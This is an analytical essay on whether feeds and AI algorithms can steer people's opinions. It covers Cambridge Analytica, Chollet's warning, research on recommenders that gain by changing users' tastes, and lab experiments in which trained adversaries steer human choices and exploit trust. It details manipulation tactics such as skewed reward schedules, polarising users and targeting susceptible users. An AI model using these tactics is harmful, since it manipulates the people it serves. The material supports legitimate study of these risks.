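To control what one person believes, a platform would need small effects to build up in that person over time. This depends on how quickly they fade. Let x be how far a feed has moved someone's opinion, e the push from one week of use, and d the fraction of any earlier movement that is still there a week later. Each week, then,

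$$x \leftarrow d\,x + e$$

Suppose each weekly push moves a person's opinion by e = 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. If none of the effect fades (d = 1), two years of pushes move the person by 10.4 points. If a tenth of the accumulated effect fades each week (d = 0.9), the total shift x levels off at e/(1 − d), which is one point. If half fades (d = 0.5), it levels off at 0.2 points. The experiments on voting, mood and ads measured something like e, but not how much of the effect lasts from week to week (d).

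### Cambridge Analytica's claims

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, claimed to change people's votes with methods similar to those Matz and colleagues had used to sell cosmetics and games. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the firm's success at winning voters over from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities.

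The firm got much of its data through a Facebook app that asked users personality questions and also collected their friends' Likes. Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) reports that 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, which collected data on another 50 to 65 million. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that in 2014 the firm and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, used this data to train an algorithm that produced personality scores. In 2019 the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had broken the law by deceiving people.

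Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to find out what Cambridge Analytica did with the data. In a letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that the firm had bought large amounts of commercial data on American voters, combined it with the Facebook data, and built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools. Some of the firm's staff were worried about their bosses' public claims about its influence. ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* reports that the regulator also doubted one of the firm's best-known claims, that it held over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults.

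The ICO found no involvement by the firm in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about UKIP's data. UKIP was a party that campaigned to leave the EU. People still often say the firm played a part in the referendum. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for example, lists the Vote Leave campaign among the firm's clients.

These investigations dealt with how the firm obtained and handled data. Finding out how many votes it changed would have required comparing voters who received its messages with similar voters who did not, and no investigator had the means to do that. Several senior figures also refused to give the ICO interviews, and a US Senate committee could not get the firm's corporate communications because British authorities had already seized them, according to a hearing transcript from the UK Parliament. It seems fairly clear that Cambridge Analytica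 exaggerated its powers, but whether it had a small effect on anyone's vote is unknown.

### Chollet's argument

Newspapers made Cambridge Analytica famous in March 2018. Chollet, who worked at Google and had created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, thought the public was worrying about the wrong company. Chollet (2018), in *Please show some conscience*, a series of tweets that a mailing list republished under that title, argued that the real danger was Facebook itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

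1. A social media feed decides which articles people read, whose opinions they see and who sees theirs. Over many years this gives it considerable power over who they become.
2. The company that runs the feed can also measure nearly everything its users do in response.
3. Anyone who can both observe a system and act on it can apply reinforcement learning to it. Facebook could watch its users' opinions and keep adjusting what they see until they hold the opinions it wants.
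4. Human minds have weaknesses that simple social manipulation exploits. These are part of our psychology, so nobody can fix them the way a programmer fixes a security flaw.
5. The loop would not need very advanced AI. So far the algorithms have been too primitive to do it well, but they are improving quickly.

Chollet concluded that AI researchers should refuse to work with Facebook. In his view, a company that controlled its users' information for long enough would be "in effect in control of your political beliefs".

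The tweets contain little about how a feed would change opinions, but they mention social reward and punishment, which advertising already uses in a weak and untargeted form. A feed could deliver both by choosing who sees a post. Suppose a feed is meant to increase support for a new airport. When Maria writes that the airport will bring jobs, the feed shows her post to friends who agree, and she gets forty likes. When she complains about the noise, it shows the post to friends who work in aviation, and she gets an argument. This is Skinner's method with likes in place of food. The feed could also show her mainly those friends who support the airport, so that support looks more common than it is. Maria would have trouble noticing any of this, because everything she sees is genuine and she never learns who was not shown her post.

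The danger, then, depends on one company meeting four conditions. It must control much of what people see, be able to measure how they respond, have algorithms good enough to connect the two, and have users who cannot defend themselves. An online shop can also observe its customers and choose what to show them, but it controls little of what they hear about politics. A newspaper in 1950 could shape opinion but could not measure each reader's response.

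A week after the tweets, Chollet published an essay, *What Worries Me About AI*. The summary on his website advises developers to give AI to users "as a tool to gain greater agency over their circumstances" instead of using it to manipulate them. He did not want to abolish these algorithms. For a feed, this advice would mean that the user sets the target. Maria could ask hers for local news from both sides of the airport dispute and nothing about celebrities, and the algorithm would learn which posts best meet that request. The loop would still run with the same data and methods, but it would select posts for Maria's purposes.

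### A loop with nobody in charge

Chollet imagined a company that wanted its users to hold particular opinions. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that similar harm could happen without anyone intending it. Engineers might tell an algorithm only to get as many clicks as possible. The algorithm could do this by showing people what they like, but it could also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict, which would help it fill their feeds with things they will click on. Russell suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm could get more clicks by making users more extreme.

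Suppose a feed shows someone 100 items a week, and the person clicks on ten of them when the selection is varied. If the feed switches to angry political posts, the person clicks on only eight a week for the first ten weeks, but then develops a taste for them and clicks on twenty. Over a year, the varied feed gets 520 clicks and the angry one gets 920. An algorithm designed to maximise the year's total should choose the angry feed, although its designers never asked it to make the user angry.

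An algorithm that maximises only the next click would not choose the angry posts, since they get fewer clicks for ten weeks. Russell's version of the argument therefore needs a system that also counts later clicks, or one that arrives at the same behaviour by accident. It also assumes that extreme users are easier to predict, an empirical claim that needs separate evidence. Researchers have since used formal models to work out when a system gains by changing users' preferences.

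*Agency engineering*, the 2022 forum post with the prediction about engineering human will, raises a related problem for AI systems that do exactly what people intend, which is a goal of many safety researchers. If such a system also influences what people intend, it can satisfy them perfectly while changing what would satisfy them. For example, an assistant that plans someone's holidays might mention beach resorts a little more often because those trips are easy to book and get good ratings. After a few years the person asks for beaches, and the assistant provides them, having done what the person wanted at each step.

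This is also a problem for Chollet's remedy, a feed whose goals the user sets. Such a feed protects users only as long as the goals are their own, and the feed helps to form those goals. The remedy still has some use, because a user who has to state a goal has a reason to think about it and can notice later that it has changed.

In 2023 a few posts on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, used Chollet's comparison with computer security. The best example is *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, by a user called trevor. The post compares the brain to badly written software, with flaws that an attacker could find by running automated tests on data from millions of people. In a "clown attack", for instance, ridiculous people promote an idea so that everyone else avoids it.

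Some of this is plausible. People do judge ideas by who holds them, and someone can find a weakness by trial and error without understanding it. But software flaws are dangerous largely because every copy of a program has the same flaw, so an attack that works on one copy works on all of them until someone fixes the flaw. The personality studies found a much weaker effect, in which a message got a slightly better response from one type of person. People can also become less vulnerable through experience. The language app's reminders, for example, lost their effect after learners had seen them a few times. The posts also suggest that companies or governments may have much stronger techniques than anyone has published. This is possible, but the lack of published evidence doesn't support it, because we would find the same lack if the techniques did not exist.

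### What a trainer of networks has that a shaper of people lacks

*AI Is Easy to Control*, a 2023 essay by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argues that developers have much more power over a neural network than anyone has over a human being, because they can easily read and change everything inside it. Many other researchers dispute that AI is easy to control. The comparison with people is still useful for testing Chollet's third premise, because it separates the parts of machine training that apply to people from those that do not.

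| Power | Over a neural network | Over a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the internal state | Every weight, exactly | Guesses from clicks, words and purchases |
| Writing to it | Any weight, directly | Only through what the person sees, hears and gains |
| Finding the right adjustment | Gradient descent computes a slope for every weight | Trial and error on visible responses |
| Undoing a failed attempt | Reload a saved version | Impossible, since the person remembers |
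| Trying things on copies | As many identical copies as the hardware allows | Other people who are similar at best |
| Controlling the data | All of it, during training | Part of the day, in competition with friends, work and other media |

The first row overstates the difference a little, because a trainer can read every weight without understanding what it does. But gradient descent works without that understanding. For a network with a billion weights, one calculation gives the slope for all of them and takes only as much computation as a few runs of the network. Someone without gradients would have to change one weight at a time and see what happened, which would take a billion runs, and a platform cannot do even that to Maria's brain.

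Reinforcement learning, however, can do without gradients through the thing it acts on, as Duolingo's bandit algorithm did. So Chollet's third premise does not fail just because people lack adjustable weights. What the algorithm does need is a measurable response, and enough responses to tell a real improvement from luck. A common rule of thumb says that, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each of two groups needs about

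$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

observations, where p is the share of people who act in the desired way and δ is the effect. If about half of people vote and a message adds 0.39 points, n is about 263,000. Facebook has that many users, but Maria votes once every year or two. No platform could ever find out from her own behaviour which message gets her to the polls. It would have to use what worked on other people and hope that she is like them.

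For clicks, by contrast, the platform needs about 3,900 items of each kind to detect a rise from 10% to 12% in how often she clicks. If she sees 100 items a day, that takes about eleven weeks. This suggests that a loop can adapt to one person quite well when its target is something the person does many times a day and the company can record. Votes are too rare, and beliefs leave no record except what people say and click on. A loop meant to change beliefs would in practice be trained on clicks or words, and might get people to say things they do not believe.

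Belrose and Pope also pointed out that parents and societies shape children without access to their brains, and mostly succeed in raising people who can live with others. Crude methods can therefore achieve a lot. But parents have a child's trust and years of daily contact, and even then they do not always get the adult they hoped for.

### How easily people change their minds

Chollet's fourth premise is that people cannot defend themselves. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued nearly the opposite in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In his view, people evolved to be careful about what others tell them, because anyone who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. They compare a claim with what they already think, ask whether the speaker is competent, and look for a motive. Mercier argued that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and work best on people who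 already lean toward the message.

Research on election campaigns gives him considerable support. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on mailings, phone calls, visits and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns could sometimes persuade people months before the vote, but the effect had usually gone by election day. In the earlier formula, e was sometimes above zero but d was well below one. In a study published in 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 political ads on about 34,000 people. Seeing an ad moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

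But campaigns are an imperfect comparison with feeds. A voter in a general election hears from both sides, so one more leaflet may do little because the other side's leaflets already counter it. Maria's feed contains no opposing side. The defences Mercier describes are also better suited to catching a doubtful claim than to noticing an omission. If her friends' complaints about noise never appear, she has no speaker to distrust. The warnings that Carrella and colleagues tried did not remove the advantage of well-targeted ads, so people who know about a technique may still respond to it.

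Chollet's best-supported premises are those about what a platform can do. Feeds select much of what their users see, and companies measure the response in great detail. Companies can therefore run a loop on their users, and the experiments with reminders and ads show that they do. But the loop optimises responses that are frequent and easy to record, which is very different from adjusting someone's opinions until they match a target.

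Chollet's premise that minds never get patched is false as he stated it, but a weaker version is reasonable. People get used to particular tricks but remain open to influence from their friends and from a biased selection of true information. His fifth premise, that primitive algorithms were the main obstacle, also looks weaker now. Meta's ad-writing model of 2025 was far more advanced than the methods Chollet described in 2018, but it increased clicks only modestly. If weak AI had been the only obstacle to Facebook controlling its users, better AI should have had a much larger effect. The lack of good measurements of what people believe and the quick fading of most persuasion are probably larger obstacles, and a better algorithm alone does not remove either.

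## 2019 to 2026: the mathematics of systems that gain by changing what people want

Russell's 2019 warning about algorithms that make people easier to predict was informal. From 2020, researchers used formal models and simulated users to work out when a system gains by changing people, and tried to design systems that would not do it. Most of this work is about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts, videos or products people see.

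### Two feeds

A simpler invented example shows exactly when a system gains by changing its user. Each week, the system gives a user either a balanced feed or a sensational one. The balanced feed produces 0.5 units of engagement a week. The sensational feed produces only 0.3 in the first week, because the user doesn't much like it. By the second week the user has acquired a taste for it, and it produces 0.9 a week from then on.

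A system that counts only the current week compares 0.5 with 0.3 and keeps the balanced feed. Over ten weeks the totals are

$$\text{balanced: } 10 \times 0.5 = 5.0 \qquad \text{sensational: } 0.3 + 9 \times 0.9 = 8.4$$

Changing the user costs 0.2 once and brings in an extra 0.4 every week afterwards, so it pays for itself by the second week.

Many systems have no fixed end date and instead discount later weeks by a factor γ, as temporal-difference learning does. The balanced feed is then worth 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² and so on, which adds up to 0.5/(1 − γ). The sensational feed is worth 0.3 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ). Changing the user pays when

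$$0.3 + \frac{0.9\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 0.3 + 0.6γ > 0.5, so γ must be greater than 1/3. Engineers usually set it much closer to 1.

The system needs only enough data to learn that a poor first week with the sensational feed leads to good weeks later.

### Why a short horizon may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to make the system count only the reward from the current step. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how reliably this works. They built very small problems in which a learner could do better later by doing worse now, and checked whether learners designed to ignore the future did so.

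In one problem, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds one point to the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A learner that counts only the current round should defect, and with ordinary training it defected.

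The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained to maximise only its reward in the current round, yet large populations often learned to cooperate. The selection step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

Companies could do something similar without noticing. If engineers run several one-step recommenders for a month and keep the one with the best monthly figures, they are selecting for recommenders that happened to change their users in profitable ways.

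Q-learning also failed, without selection. Although set to count only the current round, it ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it tended to repeat its last move, cooperation usually followed cooperation and scored 0 points, while defection usually followed defection and scored −0.5, so cooperation appeared to be the better move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Whenever the site showed a user a story, that type of user became more interested in the topic. Users who liked what they saw came back more often, and the others came back less. Population-based training made the site's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

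That last result can occur without anyone changing their mind. A site can make its audience more predictable by driving some people away, and someone who looked only at the average tastes of the remaining users could mistake this for persuasion.

As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the problem at every step, so that no learner stayed to benefit from changes it had made. This mostly worked in the small problems but not on the simulated news site.

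### A recommender that polarises its users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a learner the opposite instruction, to maximise clicks over a whole series of 30 political posts. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users included a "strong left" user who at first clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Drawing on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that posts from the opposing side make partisans more attached to their own.

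The system used Q-learning. With left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the series finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, although each one lowered expected clicks from the strong left user by about 0.3. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed mostly centrist posts to the centrist, whose views it could not shift. The strategy also carried over to users who were not included in its training.

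Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They propose testing for it by training the same system in a world where recommendations cannot change opinions, then checking whether it ever makes a different choice in the same situation. In the two-feed example, a long-horizon system trained in such a world would choose the balanced feed, because the sensational one would earn 0.3 forever. Its choice of the sensational feed in the original world is therefore tampering. Researchers can easily run this test in a simulation, but not directly on real people, because they cannot hold people's opinions fixed.

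The system gained surprisingly little from this strategy. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the series and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. A designer could therefore have avoided most of the deliberate polarising while losing few clicks. Even so, training repeatedly led to the polarising strategy.

### Penalising changes in taste

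If a system gains by changing people, designers could lower its score for doing so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this before a company tries a new recommender on its users. Their method fits a model to records of what people saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how the same people's tastes would develop under the new recommender.

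They tested it on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting tastes there. The users also drifted toward tastes that they expected to be easy to satisfy, as in a model from economics.

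A long-horizon recommender moved users strongly toward one spot on the circle, and a one-step recommender did the same less strongly. The researchers scored the items users picked against three sets of tastes: their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the "natural" tastes they would have developed if the recommender had chosen items at random. They then trained new recommenders to raise all three scores, weighted equally.

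| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender did best on engagement, but its users got nothing of value as judged by their original tastes. With the penalty, it stayed much closer to what users had originally liked. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. A company that depends on engagement would not give that up easily. The penalised recommenders' good scores are also unsurprising, because they had been trained to raise those scores.

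The surrogate model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one's score. It gave one unpenalised recommender a combined score of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on such a model could therefore underestimate the damage.

It is harder to decide what "natural" means. Ideally, the researchers would have used the tastes of a person who could see all the available content and choose freely. As a stand-in they used random recommendations, which at least aren't chosen to serve a goal. But a random feed also influences people, in ways that depend on what the platform contains. A penalty for departing from this baseline also discourages welcome changes. Someone who came to love jazz through good recommendations would count against the system as much as someone who came to love conspiracy videos, if both changes were equally large.

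### Giving no credit for changed tastes

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed removing the system's incentive to change users' tastes instead of penalising the change. The method scores each action as if the user's tastes had developed as they would have under a default action. The system then gets credit for serving those tastes well, but not for engagement it gains by changing the user's tastes.

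This solves the two-feed example. If the default is the balanced feed, the method scores the sensational feed at 0.3 every week, for a total of 3.0 over ten weeks. The balanced feed scores 5.0 and wins.

A system with no motive to change someone can still do so by accident. Suppose a celebrity feed earns 0.6 a week from the user as they are now, and gradually leaves them uninterested in anything else. The system would choose this feed because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and the user would change anyway. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if people's tastes are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. They compare such tastes to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense.

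The scores are also hard to calculate. The designers need to know how someone would respond to weeks of sensational posts if their tastes changed only as they would have with the balanced feed. Nobody observes such a person, and experiments alone can supply the answer only for effects over a single step, so the designers have to rely on a model of how tastes change. If the model is wrong, the system may regain some of its incentive to change people's tastes.

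### Should the old self or the new self judge?

All these remedies rely on some version of a person's tastes to judge the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked which version it should be. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries instead of nagging her. She ends up eating fast food and feeling truly satisfied, though the outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

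To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues used a standard model of reinforcement learning but let the person's reward function change. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a score, which here represents how the person would judge what the system does. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob scores being shown them at −100 before he believes and +100 afterwards. If the system adds up the scores Bob would give at each step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so the best policy over three or more steps is always to show him conspiracy theories.

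They also proved a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible selves and cannot return to the first. If the new self can give a higher average score in the long run than the old self ever could, a system that maximises the sum of its moment-by-moment scores will change the person, provided its horizon is long enough. The system loses score only once, when it makes the change, but gains at every step afterwards.

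Letting the old self judge would protect Bob as he is now, but it has two drawbacks. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system arrives, the system will keep him that way and push him back if he recovers. Asking him again later might not help, since he may repeat that he wants to stay as he is. The old self may also want something that will make the new self unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system serving his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, though he would score every step at −10.

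If engagement measures satisfaction, the two feeds pose the same problem. The user's old self scores ten weeks of the sensational feed at 3.0, and the new self scores them at 9.0. The total is 8.4 if the user scores each week by the preferences they have at the time. The balanced feed leaves the user unchanged and scores 5.0. Which feed scores higher therefore depends on who judges them, and more data about the user would not settle who should.

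Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The self at each moment | Rewards turning Bob into a believer |
| The self at the end | Rewards it even over a single step |
| The self at the start | Can lock people in, or make their later selves miserable |
| The selves the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve, and can still change them |
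| The self at each moment, if tastes develop as they would without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The current self, one step ahead | Can still reward harmful influence, and makes the system less capable |
| One self that the designer considers correct | Someone must choose that self, and serving it can still change the person |
| Every possible self, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

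Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the service less, and the one-step objective does not count that later loss of trust. A longer horizon would fix this, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A designer therefore cannot assume that the shortest horizon is the safest.

The researchers' own proposal, that every self must benefit, is probably the most attractive. It allows influence that everyone involved would welcome, such as a good tutor's influence on a pupil. But in Bob's case it forbids the system from doing anything, because his two selves disagree so strongly.

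The numbers in Bob's case could also describe a child who hates piano practice at first and later loves it. Many people would side with the child's later self, though they might discount Bob's second self because the system created it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not show which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

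### Governing how people change

Kanwal and Tran accept in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that AI systems will change people's preferences, and they want designers to limit how. They think the rule that every self must benefit is too conservative, because following it would often mean doing nothing. They use research in psychology and economics to divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They also separate what a system does from how it presents options and asks questions, because designers usually control the presentation and the algorithm controls what the system does.

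The system would try to improve a person's estimated well-being over time, but only in ways that respect certain limits. One of these concerns conflict between the layers. If D measures how much a person's layers disagree at time t, the limit is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \le \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the total amount of inner conflict that the designers allow. A shopping app that kept tempting someone who was trying to save money would quickly reach this limit. Another limit, on regret, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied when they look back on how things went.

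These limits fit many everyday complaints about technology, but both have a loophole. Once Alice stops caring about her health, her wants and values no longer conflict, and she regrets nothing when she looks back. A system could therefore satisfy both limits by wearing down her values until they matched her cravings. Kanwal and Tran also want protection against manipulation and false beliefs, and Alice would have to rely mostly on that. It would need a definition of manipulation, which scholars still dispute, and someone would have to decide how much change is too much. Kanwal and Tran describe their mathematics as a starting point and not a complete theory.

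### What simulated users can show

The simulations are good evidence about algorithms. They show that standard training methods can find a way to gain by changing users, even when nobody has specified it, and that a method meant to ignore the future may still take it into account.

These simulations are much weaker evidence about people, because the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users changed. In the news simulation, showing a story always increased interest in its topic. In the political simulation, opposing views made partisans more partisan. If real people became more moderate after reading opposing views, the same algorithm would have no incentive to polarise them in this way. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and warned that real settings may differ. They also noted that nobody had yet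 measured how much harmful influence recommenders have on preferences in practice.

The two-feed example shows how much depends on these rules. It assumes that every user acquires the taste. Suppose instead that only a fraction q of them do, and the rest keep giving the sensational feed 0.3 a week. The average total over ten weeks is then

$$0.3 + 9\,[\,0.9q + 0.3(1-q)\,] = 3 + 5.4q$$

This beats the balanced feed's 5.0 only if more than 37% of users change. If the true figure were 20%, a system that had to give everyone the same feed would use the balanced one.

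A system that can treat users differently needs far fewer of them to change. It could show everyone the sensational feed for two weeks, measure who responds in the second week, and return the rest to the balanced feed. Users who change yield 8.4 and the others 4.6, so the trial produces a net gain once about 11% of users change. If the system could predict who would change, it would gain from even one such user, and language models have since learned to target susceptible users in simulations. A small average effect in real people would therefore not rule out this kind of steering, because the system could still have changed a minority of them a great deal.

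Real systems may also fail to learn to change what people want, even where a simulated system does. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy if it trains for long enough. The more complex versions that companies use have no such guarantee. They also have to detect a change in users that may take months, while many other things are influencing those users.

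A surrogate model built from real records would help, but researchers could check it only against what people clicked on, because nobody can observe preferences directly. The best test would be for researchers to assign real users at random to a one-step or a long-horizon recommender, then offer everyone the same choices elsewhere after the trial ended. If the long-horizon group chose differently, its recommender would have changed what those users wanted, or at least what they chose once it no longer selected their options.

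## 2018 to 2025: laboratory tests of algorithms trained to steer people

The simulated users in the last section changed according to rules that researchers had made up. In a more direct test, researchers build the simulated user from records of real choices, train an algorithm to steer it, and then try the algorithm on new people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan did this with three simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), and the algorithm had some success in each. Other researchers have used neural networks to design images that change what people report seeing, and to find sentences that change how strongly the brain responds. All of these experiments used short sessions with very little at stake.

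### Practising on a stand-in

In the first game, a person chooses 100 times between two squares on a screen, one on the left and one on the right. After each choice they see either a smiley face, which is worth one cent, or a sad face. An algorithm decides before each choice which squares will pay, but the person finds out only about the square they pick. The algorithm's task is to make them pick one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it can't pay more for the target.

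Dezfouli and colleagues first built a surrogate model of human players, because the algorithm needed far more practice than volunteers could give it. They trained a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, on records of 484 people who had already played the game. After each choice and its result, the network updated its summary and gave a probability for the person's next choice. Training adjusted the network's weights to make those probabilities match what people had chosen.

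The researchers then froze the surrogate's weights and had the steering algorithm, which they call the adversary, play against it. Before each choice, the adversary received the surrogate's summary and a count of the rewards it had already placed, then put a reward on the left square, the right square, both or neither. It scored whenever the surrogate picked the target. The researchers trained it with a form of Q-learning for up to 900,000 steps, tried 18 combinations of settings, and kept the version that did best over 2,000 simulated games.

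They then recruited 157 new people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The surrogate now took in each person's real choices instead of making its own, and passed its updated summary to the adversary, which placed the next rewards.

These people picked the target 70% of the time, although both squares held the same number of rewards. The surrogate had picked it 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the rate may have fallen because the new players differed from the original 484. They also warn that an adversary can push a surrogate into situations the original players never met, where its predictions are poor. An adversary trained on a surrogate can therefore learn tactics that work only on the surrogate.

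### Making equal rewards look unequal

The adversary succeeded largely by controlling which rewards people found. A reward placed on a square the player doesn't pick still counts toward the 25, but the player never learns about it.

Suppose that for 50 of the 100 choices a player has a 90% chance of picking the target, and for the other 50 they are equally likely to pick either square. On average they pick the target 45 + 25 = 70 times and the other square 30 times. If the adversary puts all the rewards for both squares in the 50 predictable choices, the player finds

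$$25 \times 0.9 = 22.5 \text{ on the target} \qquad 25 \times 0.1 = 2.5 \text{ on the other square}$$

The player sees the target pay on 32% of tries and the other square on 8%, although each square pays on exactly 25 of the 100 choices. The results the player sees are accurate, but they are a badly skewed sample.

In one simulated game, the adversary created this kind of skew by first rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the surrogate was picking the target steadily, the adversary used up rewards on the other square, where the surrogate was unlikely to find them. It also rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved some rewards for later and hardly changed the surrogate's choices. Skinner had found that occasional rewards keep animals responding, and the adversary arrived at a similar schedule by trial and error. If the surrogate tried the other square, the adversary briefly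 rewarded the target more often.

Some simulated players often tried the other square, found nothing, and went back to the target on the next turn. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against artificial players that used Q-learning, which means they estimate each square's value and usually pick the one with the higher estimate. In the first half of the game, the adversary gave a few rewards on the target and none on the other square, which made these players choose the target 70–80% of the time. Toward the end, it used up the other square's rewards while giving more on the target to cancel their effect.

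The researchers then swapped the adversaries. The table shows how often each type of player picked the target.

| Adversary trained against | Surrogate fitted to Q-learning | Surrogate fitted to people | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning players | 73.8% | 58.1% | Not tested |
| Surrogate fitted to people | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

Each adversary did far worse against the type of player it had not been trained against, probably because the two types respond differently to the same rewards. For instance, hiding a reward behind a player's habit of alternating works only if the player has that habit. In simulations by Dan and Loewenstein, even a schedule that adapted to the player led Q-learners to the target only 52% of the time when it was designed for the wrong model, compared with 70% for the right one.

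Someone who wants to steer people in a particular situation therefore needs data on how people behave in it, and Dezfouli and colleagues had data from 484 complete games.

### Causing mistakes and building trust

The second game tests self-control. A player sees 350 shapes one after another and must press the space bar for one kind, which makes up 90% of the shapes, but not for the other. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes. It received no information about individual players, so it could not adapt to them.

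The researchers fitted a surrogate to data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. The new group made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 in the random-order group. That is almost a quarter more, but only about two extra in 350 responses. The adversary put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when players were more likely to make mistakes. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made players more careful. The researchers recruited the two groups separately and left out anyone with 32 or more mistakes, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

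The third game is about trust and lasts ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much of it to return. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee gets 30. Both players end up with 20 if the trustee returns a third of that, but if the trustee returns nothing, the trustee has 30 and the investor has 10.

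People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The researchers first collected 232 games in which the trustee returned random amounts, and found that people generally invested more after a generous repayment. They fitted a surrogate to these games and trained two adversaries on it, one to earn as much as possible and one to make the two players' final totals as equal as possible.

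The selfish adversary, which 209 people faced, began with high repayments and then cut them sharply. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to invest more. In the last round, when further trust could no longer raise its earnings, it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fair adversary.

The fair adversary, which 155 people faced, also started generously, because it could equalise the totals only by getting people to invest more. An investor who sends fewer than five units keeps more than 15, while the trustee receives less than 15, so the trustee ends up with less even if it returns nothing. People's investments rose over the rounds, and the final gap between the players was smaller than with the random trustee or the selfish adversary.

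Confidence tricksters have long used the selfish adversary's method, but the researchers did not program either adversary to win people's trust. They gave each one a score to maximise, and both learned to be generous first because that led people to invest. One then exploited the investor and the other treated them fairly because the researchers had given them different scores to maximise.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

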